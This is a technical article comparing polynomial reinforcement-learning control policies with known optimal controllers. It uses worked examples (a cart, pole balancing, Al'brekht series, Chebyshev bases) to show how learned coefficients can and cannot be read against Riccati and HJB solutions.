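# Polynomial Reinforcement-Learning Policies and Their Comparison with Known Optimal Controllers

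## What a polynomial policy is, and what it means to inspect one

A polynomial policy is a control rule that computes its action as a polynomial in a system's measured state, such as the position and speed of a vehicle. Its coefficients come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. Most current systems store the rule in a neural network with thousands or millions of weights. A polynomial can be far shorter, sometimes fitting on one line. For a few control problems, engineers and mathematicians have derived the best possible rule as a formula, so one can compare the learned formula with it term by term.

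How useful that comparison is depends on what a reader can learn from a formula. A small example shows most of what can be learned.

### A cart on a track

A frictionless cart runs on a straight, level track. Its position x is its distance in metres to the right of a target mark, and v is its velocity. Ten times a second, a computer reads x and v and sets a push u, from −1 (full left) to +1 (full right), which accelerates the cart by u metres per second squared. The pair (x, v) is the *state*, meaning everything about the past that matters for what happens next. The push is the *action*. The rule that maps state to action is the *policy*, which control engineers call a "controller" or "feedback law". The cart and its policy together form the *closed loop*, in which the state determines the action and the action changes the state.

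Suppose that each step earns a reward of −(x² + 0.1u²). The reward is worst when the cart is far from the mark, with a small charge for pushing hard. The *return* of a run adds these rewards up, and later ones count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning* (Hein, Limmer and Runkler, 2020) uses a γ of 0.97 and a horizon of 100 steps to train controllers that balance a pole on a moving cart, so the last reward counts about a twentieth as much as the first. When chance affects the outcome, the goal is the highest average return.

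The crudest way to learn is to pick some coefficients, run the cart, note the return, change the coefficients a little and run it again, keeping the change if the return went up. Practical methods need fewer runs. Botteghi and Fasel (2024), in *Parametric PDE Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Differentiable L0-Sparse Polynomial Policies*, used an "actor-critic" algorithm, which trains a second function, the critic, to estimate the return that follows an action in a given state. That estimate shows which way to move the policy's coefficients. Their critic was an ordinary neural network, as is the one in *HypEMBER* (2026), which reuses their method. Only the policy is polynomial, then. The critic is still opaque, but it isn't needed once training ends.

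Optimal control, an older engineering discipline, poses the same problem as minimizing a total *cost* instead of maximizing a return. The cost of each step here is x² + 0.1u². Botteghi and Fasel define their reward as minus this cost, so the policy with the highest return is also the one with the lowest total cost. Optimal control classically starts from equations for how the system moves, and in the best-known case it finds the optimal formula by solving a matrix equation called the Riccati equation. Reinforcement learning can work from experience instead, without equations for the system.

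### Reading a polynomial

Here is a linear policy for the cart, with illustrative numbers and the result clipped to the range from −1 to 1:

u = −0.8x − 1.2v

Engineers call the two coefficients *gains*. The minus sign on 0.8x means that a cart to the right of the mark gets a push to the left. The velocity term opposes the cart's motion, so it acts as a brake. There is no constant term, so a cart at rest on the mark gets no push. If training had left a constant of 0.05, the cart would settle where 0.05 − 0.8x = 0, about six centimetres to the right of the mark. The action at any state takes a few seconds to work out. For example, x = 0.5 and v = −0.2 give −0.4 + 0.24 = −0.16, a gentle push left.

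A cubic policy in two variables has ten coefficients:

u = c₀ + c₁x + c₂v + c₃x² + c₄xv + c₅v² + c₆x³ + c₇x²v + c₈xv² + c₉v³

Suppose six of them are zero and the rest give

u = −0.8x − 1.2v + 0.1x³ − 0.3v³

Every surviving term has odd degree, so reversing the signs of x and v reverses the push, and the policy treats left and right alike. A leftover x², xv or v² term would break that symmetry. On a level track, such a term would point to, for example, a biased sensor or training runs that mostly started on one side. The cubic terms hardly change the push near the mark (at x = 0.5, v = −0.2 it is −0.145 instead of −0.16), but they matter further out. For a cart at rest the push is −0.8x + 0.1x³, which falls to zero at x = √8, about 2.83 metres, and beyond that point the push is away from the mark. A track that runs two metres either way is too short for this to happen, but on a longer one,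 a cart released at three metres would drive off the end. Finding this takes only school algebra and no simulation, which is probably the best argument for polynomial policies.

The size of a term needs more care than its sign. Botteghi and Fasel trained cubic policies on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a model of instabilities in flame fronts and fluids, with eight sensors m₁ to m₈, eight actuators and a parameter μ that varies from one instance to the next. For the fourth actuator they print

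a₄ = tanh(−7.524m₄ + 0.226m₃² − 2.128m₃m₇ − 2.659m₈μ − 0.691m₁μ² − 0.317μ³)

where tanh is a smooth function that squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The first term is easy: the actuator pushes against the reading of its own sensor. Botteghi and Fasel also point to m₁ as a sign that distant readings are essential. But μ never exceeds 0.25 in size in their tests, so the multiplier on m₁ is at most 0.043, against 7.524 on m₄, and the last term never adds more than 0.005. The terms with m₇ and m₈ support their point much better. To judge a coefficient, then, a reader also has to know the range of the variable it multiplies. (Units matter in the same way. Measure the cart's position in centimetres and its gain shrinks a hundredfold, with no change in what the cart does.)

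### The same cart with a neural network

In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of x and v, adds a constant and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. The action is a weighted sum of what comes out, plus another constant. A common choice for the nonlinear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A network with two such units might read

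u = 0.2·max(0, 5 − 4x − 6v) − 2·max(0, −0.5 − 0.4x − 0.6v) − 1

At x = 0.5 and v = −0.2 this gives 0.2 × 4.2 − 0 − 1 = −0.16, the same push as the linear policy. In fact it gives the same push at *every* state, because this network is the linear policy, clipping included. Few people would see that by looking at it. The left-right symmetry is invisible too. Now divide the first unit's incoming numbers by 5 and multiply its outgoing weight by 5, then double the second unit's incoming numbers and halve its outgoing weight:

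u = max(0, 1 − 0.8x − 1.2v) − max(0, −1 − 0.8x − 1.2v) − 1

The function has not changed at all, and the gains are now in plain view.

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general identities. A unit has incoming weights w, a constant b and an outgoing weight a. Reordering the units does not change their sum, and neither does replacing (w, b, a) by (αw, αb, a/α) for any positive α, provided that the nonlinear function σ satisfies σ(αz) = ασ(z), as ReLU does. A large weight in a ReLU network therefore means nothing by itself, since a compensating change elsewhere can make it any size. The function tanh does not allow this rescaling, but *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) notes that flipping the signs of a tanh unit's incoming weights, constant and outgoing weight does not change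 the network's function.

Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) proved in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* that reordering and positive rescaling are the only maps of the whole parameter space that preserve the function of every ReLU network, within a broad class of regular maps called quasianalytic. Rescaling makes one parameter redundant for each hidden unit. The smallest networks in *From Parameters to Behaviors* (2025), for a simulated car with a position and a velocity, have a single layer of four units and 17 weights and constants. If the units are ReLUs, rescaling makes four of these parameters redundant. The four units can be arranged in 24 orders, and a layer of 64 units in about 10⁸⁹.

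Particular networks can have further coincidences. For example, if a ReLU unit outputs zero everywhere on the track, its outgoing weight can take any value without changing the network's output there.

Once a polynomial's building blocks are fixed, only one set of coefficients gives a particular policy. Suppose two cubic policies give the same push at every position x and velocity v in some rectangle. Their difference is then zero throughout the rectangle. For any fixed v in the range, this difference is a polynomial in x of degree at most three, which can have at most three zeros unless all its coefficients are zero. It has infinitely many zeros, so all its coefficients are zero. Each of these coefficients is itself a polynomial in v that is zero across the whole range of v, so by the same argument its own coefficients are zero. The two policies therefore have identical coefficients.

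That argument assumes that the building blocks are fixed, and changing them changes the coefficients. *Chebyshev Policies and the Mountain Car Problem* (2026) builds policies from Chebyshev polynomials instead of plain powers, and trains them as drop-in replacements for networks. With T₁ = x and T₃ = 4x³ − 3x, the same function −0.8x + 0.1x³ is written −0.725T₁ + 0.025T₃, so a quoted coefficient means little unless the basis is given too. The argument also depends on the rectangle. If all the data come from runs along the line v = −0.5x, then −0.8x − 1.2v and −x − 1.6v both reduce to −0.2x, and the data cannot distinguish them. Clipping has a similar effect, because the coefficients cannot be recovered from the output wherever the push is at its limit.

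### What is fair to say about networks

Botteghi and Fasel count it in favour of their controllers that one can write them in *closed form*, meaning as an explicit finite formula that anyone can evaluate directly. Networks pass that test too. *Boundary Control of a Modified Timoshenko-Ehrenfest Beam via Reduced-Order Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the core of its network policy for a vibrating beam in one line:

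μ(s) = W₃ tanh(W₂ tanh(W₁s + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

The policy draws each action at random from a bell curve centred on μ(s), which provides the variation needed for learning by trial and error. The drawback is that the formula for μ(s) is long, since the matrix W₂ alone holds 4,096 numbers.

Agreeing on a standard version of each network partly solves the lack of uniqueness. One such standard scales every unit's incoming weights to length one and sorts the units. Zhao and colleagues describe several uses of this idea. In the cart's network, this standard would give both units the same incoming weights, making the linear rule easier to see.

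A ReLU policy also has an algebraic form. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cohan, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how such a policy divides the states into regions, each defined by a pattern of active and inactive units. Within a region, the action is a linear function of the state plus a constant. The cart's network has three regions, for full left, full right and the linear policy in between. The policies in that paper had between 32 and 192 units, and the density of regions rose roughly in proportion to the number of units, so inspecting one of them means reading many small linear policies and a map of their borders. Wabartha and Pineau designed a network, the HyperCombinator, that limits the number of linear pieces to a chosen small number, and they report a trade-off with performance.

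Polynomials are still special in that their sums, products and derivatives are also polynomials. If the equations of motion are polynomial, so is the closed loop, at least where no clipping or tanh is applied, and this allows methods of proof that cannot be used with a general network. The claim that polynomials are easier to read is weaker, because a short network is easier to read than a polynomial with hundreds of terms.

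### Reading, matching and behaving

Three questions about a learned formula are easy to confuse: whether a person can read it, whether it equals the optimum, and whether the closed loop behaves well.

Hein and colleagues give a case where the answers differ. For their pole on a cart they computed a linear-quadratic regulator, the optimal controller for linear dynamics and quadratic cost. With θ for the lean of the pole, ρ for the position of the cart and dots for rates of change, it is

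u = 38.8θ + 10.1θ̇ + 2.8ρ + 3.9ρ̇

while one of their learning methods produced

u = 6.98θ + 2θ̇ + ρ + 0.94ρ̇

Both rules are readable, but their gains on the angle differ by a factor of more than five. Hein and colleagues note that the ratio of the first two gains is similar, at 3.8 against 3.5. The ratio of the angle gain to the position gain is less similar, at about 14 against 7. Yet the learned rule did better on the benchmark, with a penalty of 2.73 against 3.01. The regulator is optimal for a linear model, a quadratic cost and unlimited force, whereas the benchmark caps the force at 10 newtons and scores each step as 0, −0.1 or −1. Because the regulator is optimal for a slightly different problem, the mismatch is little evidence of how good the learned rule is. Neural network policies that Hein and colleagues class as non-interpretable averaged a penalty of 2.83 on the same test, so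 they performed about as well as the two readable rules.

The gain on ρ is positive in both formulas, so a cart to the right of centre gets a push further to the right. The push tips the pole to the left, and the cart then has to move left to catch it, which brings the cart back towards the centre. A reader who doesn't consider how the cart and pole move could mistake the positive gain for a sign error.

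A reader who has only the formula cannot tell whether the simple cart will settle, because that also depends on how often the computer takes readings. With ten readings a second, u = −0.8x − 1.2v brings the cart to rest at the mark. If the computer takes a reading only every two seconds and holds the push steady in between, the same formula makes small swings nearly double from each reading to the next.

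Whether a policy performs well also depends on the objective used to judge it. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) describes a policy trained to drive an underpowered car out of a valley and reach the hilltop in as few steps as possible. It took 83.8 steps on average over 1,000 runs, but it arrived faster than 0.02 units of speed, a safety limit added afterwards. The original objective did not reward slowing down, so even a policy that was exactly optimal for it could have broken the limit.

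## Optimal controllers that can be written as formulas

An optimal controller is derived from specific equations of motion and a specific cost function, and it is optimal only for those. The regulator for Hein and colleagues' pole is one example.

### From the value of a state to the best action

The classical theory is simplest in continuous time, without discounting and with no limit on the size of the action. Let x stand for the whole state and suppose that the equations of motion are

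dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

Here f, the *drift*, is what the system does when left alone, and g translates the action into motion. Engineers call such a system *control-affine*, because doubling u doubles its effect. The total cost of a run is

J = ½ ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

from the start to the end of time. The matrix Q sets the price of being away from the target and R the price of effort. With one state and one action, the integrand is just qx² + ru². The *value function* V(x) is the lowest total cost that any policy can achieve from state x.

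The Harvard lecture notes *Continuous-time Optimal Control* derive an equation for V by cutting time into short steps. Apply some action u for a short time δ. The run pays for that step and then continues from a slightly different state, where the lowest remaining cost is V at that state. If u was the best choice, the two parts add up to V(x), and otherwise they add up to more. Over the step, V changes by about ∇Vᵀ(f + gu)δ, where ∇V is the gradient, the list of slopes of V in each direction of the state. V(x) cancels from both sides, which leaves

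0 = min over u of [½xᵀQx + ½uᵀRu + ∇Vᵀ(f + gu)]

This is the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) equation*. As a function of u the bracket is an upward-opening parabola, so its lowest point is where its slope Ru + gᵀ∇V is zero:

u* = −R⁻¹gᵀ∇V

The best action pushes the state down the slope of V, and it pushes harder where the slope is steep or effort is cheap. Putting u* back gives an equation for V alone, in the form that Corbin and Kramer (2024), in *Computing Solutions to the Polynomial-Polynomial Regulator Problem*, start from:

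0 = ∇Vᵀf − ½∇VᵀgR⁻¹gᵀ∇V + ½xᵀQx

The slopes of V appear squared, which makes the equation hard. For most systems nobody can write down a solution.

When there is a solution, one can use it to price any other policy. For an arbitrary action u, the bracket in the HJB equation equals ½(u − u*)ᵀR(u − u*). (This is "completing the square", a device that Krener (2020), in *Al'brekht's Method in Infinite Dimensions*, uses to derive the optimal controllers below.) Adding it up along a run that ends at the target gives

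J = V(x₀) + ½ ∫ (u − u*)ᵀR(u − u*) dt

where x₀ is the starting state. The second term is the policy's *regret*, the amount by which it falls short of the optimum. Regret builds up only in states that the run passes through, so two formulas can differ enormously elsewhere at no cost. It also depends on the actions and not on the coefficients as such.

The derivation assumes that V is differentiable everywhere. Where V has kinks, other methods are used, such as Pontryagin's principle, which works along a single trajectory. Without a penalty on effort, the optimum may not be unique. In one example from the lecture notes, a point moves at a speed of at most 1, and only its distance from zero at a fixed final time counts. Moving towards zero at full speed is optimal, although the velocity given by this formula jumps from one extreme to the other at zero. But when there is more than enough time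 left to reach zero, every other action is optimal as well, so a learned policy can differ from the formula there and still be optimal.

### Linear dynamics and quadratic cost

Suppose that the drift is linear, f(x) = Ax, and that g is a constant matrix B. Try V = ½xᵀPx, a quadratic with an unknown symmetric matrix P. Its gradient is Px, and the HJB equation becomes

AᵀP + PA − PBR⁻¹BᵀP + Q = 0

The optimal action is u = −R⁻¹BᵀPx, where P solves the Riccati equation, so it is exactly linear in the state. The equation can have several solutions, but under mild conditions exactly one makes the closed loop stable. Roughly, the action must be able to influence every unstable motion, and each such motion must affect the cost.

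The frictionless cart makes a good test case. Control engineers call it the *double integrator*, since the push changes the velocity and the velocity changes the position. With position x and velocity v, the equations are dx/dt = v and dv/dt = u. Give x², v² and u² equal weights of 1 and write V = ½(ax² + 2bxv + cv²). The Riccati equation then reduces to

b² = 1,  a = bc,  c² = 1 + 2b

If b were −1, c² would be −1, so b = 1. V cannot be negative, so c = √3, and therefore a = √3. The action is −(bx + cv), or

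u = −x − 1.732v

Krener, Aguilar and Hunt give the same result in *Series solutions of HJB equations*. A learned linear policy for this problem has two gains, and the optimal value of each is known.

The targets move with the cost, however. The cart's original cost was x² + 0.1u², with no charge for velocity. The same algebra then gives gains of 1/√0.1 ≈ 3.16 on position and √(2 × 3.16) ≈ 2.51 on velocity. The cart is the same, and the correct position gain has more than tripled. (Discounting and ten readings a second would shift these numbers again.)

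### A nonlinear problem with an exact answer

Exact answers for nonlinear systems are rare, but this one takes only a few lines. There is a single state x, and the drift pushes it away from zero, harder the further out it is:

dx/dt = x³ + u,  J = ½ ∫ (x² + u²) dt

With V′ for the slope of V, the HJB equation is V′x³ − ½V′² + ½x² = 0. This is an ordinary quadratic equation in V′, with solutions x³ ± x√(1 + x⁴). V has to rise on both sides of zero, which selects the plus sign, and u* = −V′:

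u* = −x³ − x√(1 + x⁴)

The first term cancels the drift, leaving dx/dt = −x√(1 + x⁴), so the state converges to zero from any starting point. Integrating V′ gives a cost of 0.824 when the state starts at x = 1.

The formula fits on one line. Near zero, the action is nearly −x. Far from zero, √(1 + x⁴) is nearly x², so the action approaches −2x³, twice the size of the drift. Because of the square root, the formula is not a polynomial, so a learned polynomial has no exact list of coefficients to recover, although there is a natural candidate for such a list.

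### Al'brekht's method

In 1961 E. G. Al'brekht showed how to build the optimal controller as a power series, one degree at a time, without knowing the exact answer. In the cubic example, write the slope of V as an unknown series

V′ = p₁x + p₂x² + p₃x³ + …

and put it into the HJB equation, rearranged as V′² = x² + 2x³V′. The two sides must agree for every power of x.

- For x²: p₁² = 1. This is the Riccati equation of the problem. The root p₁ = 1 makes the closed loop settle near zero, and −1 does not.
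- For x³: 2p₁p₂ = 0, so p₂ = 0.
- For x⁴: 2p₁p₃ + p₂² = 2p₁, so p₃ = 1.
- For x⁶: 2p₁p₅ + 2p₂p₄ + p₃² = 2p₃. The x⁵ equation gives p₄ = 0, so p₅ = ½.

Only the first equation is quadratic in its unknown. After that, each new coefficient appears once, multiplied by 2p₁, next to numbers already worked out. Continuing to x¹⁰ gives p₇ = 0 and p₉ = −⅛, so

u = −x − x³ − x⁵/2 + x⁹/8 − …

The same method works for systems with many states, but the algebra is longer. The method replaces the dynamics and the cost by their Taylor series around the target. The lowest-order terms form a linear-quadratic problem, and the Riccati equation gives the quadratic part of V and the linear part of the policy. The only unknown in the cubic terms of the HJB equation is then the cubic part of V, because the quadratic part of the policy drops out at this order. The unknown coefficients enter linearly, so a system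 of linear equations determines them. The formula for u* then gives the quadratic part of the policy from the cubic part of V, and the same steps are repeated for the next degree.

Krener explains why these linear equations always have exactly one solution. At the cubic stage, they could fail to have one only if some sum of three eigenvalues (rates of growth or decay) of the linear closed loop were zero. That loop settles to equilibrium, so every eigenvalue has a negative real part and no such sum can be zero. The same argument works for sums of four or more eigenvalues.

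The method gives a series, which may converge only near the point around which it was built. According to *Patchy Solutions of Hamilton Jacobi Bellman Partial Differential Equations*, Lukes showed that under suitable conditions Al'brekht's series converges locally to the true solution. In the cubic example, it converges up to |x| = 1, although nothing special happens to the system there. The limit comes from complex numbers of size 1 at which 1 + x⁴ is zero. A power series cannot converge beyond the nearest such point, even if the state is always real.

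### Where the truncated series goes wrong

In practice one has to stop the series somewhere. For the cubic example, everything that follows from stopping can be worked out by hand or with a short numerical integration:

| Policy | Starts from which it settles | Cost from x = 1 | Action at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | all | 0.8239 | −16.2 |
| Degree 1 | between −1 and 1 | never settles | −2 |
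| Degree 3 | all | 0.8333 | −10 |
| Degree 5 | all | 0.8241 | −26 |
| Degree 9 | between −1.53 and 1.53 | 0.8239 | +38 |
| Degree 13 | all | 0.8239 | −474 |

The degree-1 policy, u = −x, has exactly the right linear-quadratic gain, so a learned gain of this value would match the theory perfectly. But the closed loop is dx/dt = x³ − x, and above x = 1 the drift x³ is larger than the control can cancel. From x = 1.1, the state goes to infinity in less than one unit of time. Krener gives a similar case, a heated rod whose temperature feeds its own growth. Under the optimal linear feedback, the rod's temperature diverges when it starts at any uniform value just above 1.

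Adding the cubic term fixes this. With u = −x − x³ the closed loop is dx/dt = −x, which settles from everywhere, and the cost from x = 1 is only about 1% above the optimum. Each further term improves the policy a little more at x = 1, but not at x = 2. There, the ninth-degree policy pushes the state away from zero, and the state diverges from any starting point beyond about 1.53. With the thirteenth-degree policy the state settles again, but the push at x = 2 is about 29 times the optimal one. The seventeenth-degree policy fails beyond about 1.31. Outside the range where the series converges, the highest-degree term dominates, and its sign depends on where the series is cut off.

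A different cubic does much better over a wide range. Fit a polynomial of the form ax + bx³ to the exact optimum by least squares between x = −2 and x = 2, and the result is roughly

u = −0.55x − 1.88x³

Both coefficients are far from those of the series, which are −1 and −1. But from x = 2 this policy has a total cost of 8.66, compared with 8.65 for the optimum and 11.33 for the cubic from the series. From x = 1 the series cubic is slightly better, with a cost of 0.833 compared with 0.839. Reinforcement learning optimizes performance over the states visited in training, so a learned cubic is more likely to resemble the fitted one. A mismatch with Al'brekht's coefficients would therefore be weak evidence, on its own, that the cubic had been learned badly.

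The choice of state variables matters as well. Krener and colleagues took the double integrator and relabelled its states, with sin x₁ in place of the position and x₂ − x₁³/3 in place of the velocity. The optimum −x − 1.732v became

u = −sin x₁ − 1.732(x₂ − x₁³/3)

which is no longer a polynomial, though the physical controller is the same. Since they knew the answer, they could check Al'brekht's method against it. The computed coefficients up to the third degree were correct to about fifteen decimal places. Even so, the region of starts for which they could guarantee settling was small, although the untruncated controller has no such trouble. Their estimate is cautious, since some starts outside the region may settle too. Going to the fifth degree enlarged it in this example, but they note that a higher degree does not always do so.

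Sjöberg and Glad (2008), in *Rational Approximation of Nonlinear Optimal Control Problems*, study another problem with an exact solution, dx/dt = (1 + x)u, for which the optimal policy under their cost is u = −√2 ln(1 + x). This policy is linear in ln(1 + x) but an infinite power series in x. Truncating the series after the quadratic term gives a policy that pushes x away from the target when x is above 2. They list common problems with truncated series: the estimated cost tends to grow too fast, it often turns negative, and the policy may work only in a small region. To reduce these problems, they use a ratio of two polynomials, which can match the series near the target while growing more slowly far away. This usually takes more computation, and the policy is no longer a polynomial.

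### Polynomial regulators for larger systems

For decades the algebra limited Al'brekht's method to small problems, and engineers did some of it by hand. Software now does it. The software company JuliaHub gives an example in JuliaHub's *Polynomial-quadratic control design*, the documentation for its tool: a controller for the Lorenz system, three equations famous for their chaotic behaviour, with a control input added to the first. The second-degree policy, rounded, is

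u = −23.71x₁ − 18.49x₂ + 0.58x₁x₃ + 0.07x₂x₃

The formula lacks five of the nine non-constant terms that a quadratic in three variables can have. They are missing because the Lorenz equations stay the same if x₁, x₂ and u all change sign, so the optimal action must change sign when x₁ and x₂ do. This symmetry rules out terms such as x₃ and x₁², and a learned policy with a sizeable x₃ term would therefore be suspect.

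Corbin and Kramer call their version the *polynomial-polynomial regulator*, because it accepts polynomial dynamics and polynomial costs. Their first example is a model of the F-8 Crusader, a jet fighter. Its three states are the angle of attack (the angle at which the air meets the wing), the pitch and the rate of rotation, and the action is the angle of the tail elevator. A gust has raised the angle of attack to 25 degrees, past the stall at 23.5. All of their controllers recover the aircraft from there, at these costs:

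| Degree of the policy | Cost |
|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 0.0532 |
| 3 | 0.0445 |
| 5 | 0.0406 |
| 7 | 0.0394 |

The seventh-degree policy has a cost about 26% lower than the linear one. As the starting angle rises to 27, 30 and 35 degrees, the controllers begin to fail, but those of higher degree keep working at larger angles. They do so by moving the elevator faster, and the model sets no limit on that speed, as a real aircraft would. The falling costs show that the extra terms help, but because the exact optimum is unknown, it is unclear how much further the cost could fall.

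The second example has 129 states and uses the Allen–Cahn equation, which models a mixture separating into two phases along a line. Three actuators have to move the boundary between the phases to a chosen place. In the mildest of three settings, the linear policy has a cost of 5,476, the quadratic policy 4,339 and the cubic policy 1,372, which is about 75% lower than the linear policy. Part of that gap may arise because the cost includes fourth powers of the deviations, which the linear-quadratic derivation ignores, so the linear policy was never designed for the full objective. The cubic policy is a formula only in the literal sense, since a cubic in 129 variables can have 374,659 terms for each actuator.

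Corbin and Kramer warn that some systems settle from every starting state under the linear policy but only from nearby states once higher-degree terms are added. Their follow-up, *Nonlinear Feedback Control in High Dimensions using the Polynomial-Polynomial Regulator* (Corbin and Kramer, 2026), gives a pendulum as an example. The controller must bring the pendulum upright and keep it there, and the cost depends only on the torque used. The pendulum starts hanging straight down with exactly enough speed to coast to the top, so the best controller does nothing and the optimal cost is zero. The linear policy speeds the pendulum up and then has to brake, which gives a cost of 0.449. The cubic policy is slightly worse at 0.486, but the cost falls to 0.065 for the fifth-degree policy and 0.00016 for the ninth-degree policy. Yet of the five policies whose motion they mapped, with degrees from 1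 to 9, only the linear one brings the pendulum upright from every starting state.

The same pendulum shows that the estimated value function can be unreliable far from the target. At that start, the true V is zero. The fourth-degree estimate, which belongs to the cubic policy, is −2.61, which is impossible because a cost made of squares cannot be negative.

Adding only some of the next-degree terms can also make a policy worse. In another test, Corbin and Kramer used a 99-state model of a changing probability distribution, for which Breiten, Kunisch and Pfeiffer had earlier computed the optimal control signal numerically. The optimal cost is 0.11471. The linear policy has a cost of 0.12047, the quadratic 0.11533 and the cubic 0.11472, so the cubic policy is almost optimal. In this system the effect of the action depends on the state, so the quadratic part of the optimal policy has two sources,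 the state-dependent g and the cubic part of V. Breiten, Kunisch and Pfeiffer had built their polynomials differently, and their simplest policy left out the second source. Its cost was 0.12923, higher than the linear policy's, and its initial action had the wrong sign.

In a 14-state version of the phase-separation problem, the fifth-degree policy has a slightly lower cost than the linear one close to the target, 0.667 against 0.678, but a much higher cost from the furthest start, 35.4 against 5.4. Corbin and Kramer then added artificial penalties, found by trial and error, to the cost used in the derivation, and derived a cubic policy from the modified cost. Judged by the original cost, the cubic policy scored 3.8 from the furthest start and still beat the linear one close to the target. Its coefficients are not those of the true optimum's series, yet over this range it does better on the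 original cost than the fifth-degree policy, which does use that series.

The follow-up also extends the method to 103,041 states, in a finely divided two-dimensional version of the same problem. It computes the linear part of the policy in full, but the higher-degree terms only along the ten directions that matter most to the quadratic part of V. The computation takes about five minutes on a laptop. Without this restriction, storing the fourth-degree part of V alone would take about 900 exabytes, or 900 billion gigabytes.

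## Which policies polynomials can represent

Few optimal controllers are polynomials. The formula in the scalar cubic example contains a square root, and Sjöberg and Glad's contains a logarithm. A polynomial can still approximate either formula, in the sense of Karl Weierstrass's 1885 theorem.

### What density guarantees

Take a closed, bounded region of states, such as all positions within two metres of the cart's mark and all speeds up to two metres per second. Let k be any continuous policy on that region. By the version of the theorem for several variables, for every tolerance ε > 0 there is a polynomial p with

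|k(x) − p(x)| < ε

at every state x in the region. Mathematicians call polynomials *dense* in the continuous functions for this reason. In machine learning the usual word is *universal*, and *Chebyshev Policies and the Mountain Car Problem* uses both for its policies. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines universality for policies in the same way, by the largest difference in action at any state of the region. Neural networks have the property too, so density is no reason to prefer polynomials.

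The theorem does not limit the degree required. For the function |x| between −1 and 1, which has a single kink at zero, the smallest worst-case error of a degree-n polynomial is about 0.28/n. A tolerance of 0.01 therefore requires a degree of about 28, and a tolerance of 0.001 requires about 280. Smoother functions need much lower degrees, but for any rate of convergence chosen in advance, there are continuous functions whose error shrinks more slowly. The theorem also does not guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the polynomial, or that the polynomial will be sensible outside the region.

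A policy can also choose nearly optimal actions and still have a much higher cost. Adding 0.01 to the optimal policy for the double integrator, u = −x − 1.732v, makes the cart settle slightly off target, as the leftover constant did in the earlier cart example. The cart then incurs a small cost every second forever, so the total cost is infinite. With a discount factor or a fixed run length, the added cost would be negligible. Forcing the constant term to zero eliminates it.

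### Counting coefficients

A polynomial of degree d in n variables has up to

C(n + d, d) = (n + d)! / (n! d!)

coefficients. Each term is one way of sharing out d factors among the n variables and the number 1, and the formula counts the ways. For the cart, with two variables and degree 3, it gives the ten coefficients of the general cubic.

| Inputs | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
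| 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 9 | 10 | 55 | 220 |
| 17 | 18 | 171 | 1,140 |
| 376 | 377 | 71,253 | 9,001,629 |

These counts are for a single action. Botteghi and Fasel's flame-front problem has nine inputs, counting μ, and eight actuators, so a full cubic policy for it has 1,760 coefficients, or 220 per actuator. The formula they print for the fourth actuator keeps six of them. The half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner common in reinforcement-learning tests, has 17 inputs, and one version of a simulated humanoid has 376. A full quadratic policy for that humanoid has 71,253 coefficients for each joint, too many for anyone to read.

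A polynomial with few inputs can have a high degree without needing many coefficients. With two inputs, a degree-20 polynomial has 231 coefficients, about as many as a cubic with nine inputs.

Leaving out the products of different variables reduces the number of terms. *Beyond ReLU* (Yazdannik, Tayefi and Sanisales, 2025) computes polynomials of each input separately, which gives 20 features for four inputs and degree 4, compared with 70 terms in the full polynomial. A policy that only added up these features could not respond more strongly to velocity v at one position x than at another, because that requires a term like xv. *Beyond ReLU* passes the features to a neural network, which can combine them, but the result is no longer a polynomial.

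### Chebyshev polynomials and the coefficient of x

The first four Chebyshev polynomials are

T₀ = 1,  T₁ = x,  T₂ = 2x² − 1,  T₃ = 4x³ − 3x

and each later one follows from the two before it by Tₙ₊₁ = 2xTₙ − Tₙ₋₁. They satisfy Tₙ(cos θ) = cos nθ, so on the interval from −1 to 1 they swing between −1 and 1 like a wave and never leave that range.

Plain powers behave worse numerically than Chebyshev polynomials. On the same interval, x⁸ and x¹⁰ are both nearly flat in the middle and steep at the ends. Their similarity is 0.997 (1 means the same shape, 0 means unrelated) under the Chebyshev weighting, which counts states near the ends more heavily. The similarity of T₈ and T₁₀ is exactly 0. A learning algorithm using plain powers can therefore raise one coefficient and lower the other by nearly the same amount with hardly any effect on the action, and noise in the data can push both to large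 values that cancel.

*Spectral Path Regression* (2026) points to another property: among all polynomials of degree n with the same leading coefficient, Tₙ has the smallest maximum size on the interval. This shows in how gracefully a Chebyshev formula shortens. The power x³ is

x³ = (3T₁ + T₃)/4

Dropping the T₃ term leaves 0.75x, which is never more than 0.25 away from x³. No other straight line does better. Dropping the cubic term from the plain formula leaves nothing at all, and an error of up to 1. (Yazdannik and colleagues describe Chebyshev polynomials as giving the best polynomial approximation of any continuous function. In general a shortened Chebyshev series is only close to the best.)

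The change of building blocks does not enlarge the set of policies. As *Spectral Embedding via Chebyshev Bases for Robust DeepONet Approximation* (2025) notes, every polynomial on the interval has an exact Chebyshev form. But the printed numbers change, as they did for the cart's −0.8x + 0.1x³, and scaling each input to fit the interval changes them again. On a track that runs two metres either way, the scaled position is s = x/2, and the same push becomes

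−1.0T₁(s) + 0.2T₃(s)

The coefficient of the "linear" term is now −1.0, although the gain at the mark is still −0.8. To recover the gain, one has to collect the slope that every odd Chebyshev polynomial has at zero, and then undo the scaling:

gain = (c₁ − 3c₃ + 5c₅ − …)/2

Here that is (−1.0 − 0.6)/2 = −0.8. If the track ran from −1 to 3 metres, the scaled position would be (x − 1)/2, and the linear policy −0.8x would gain a constant term of −0.8 when written in that variable. This constant comes from the shift in coordinates and is not a bias in the policy. Comparing the learned formula with a Riccati gain or with Al'brekht's coefficients makes sense only after it is converted back to the original variables.

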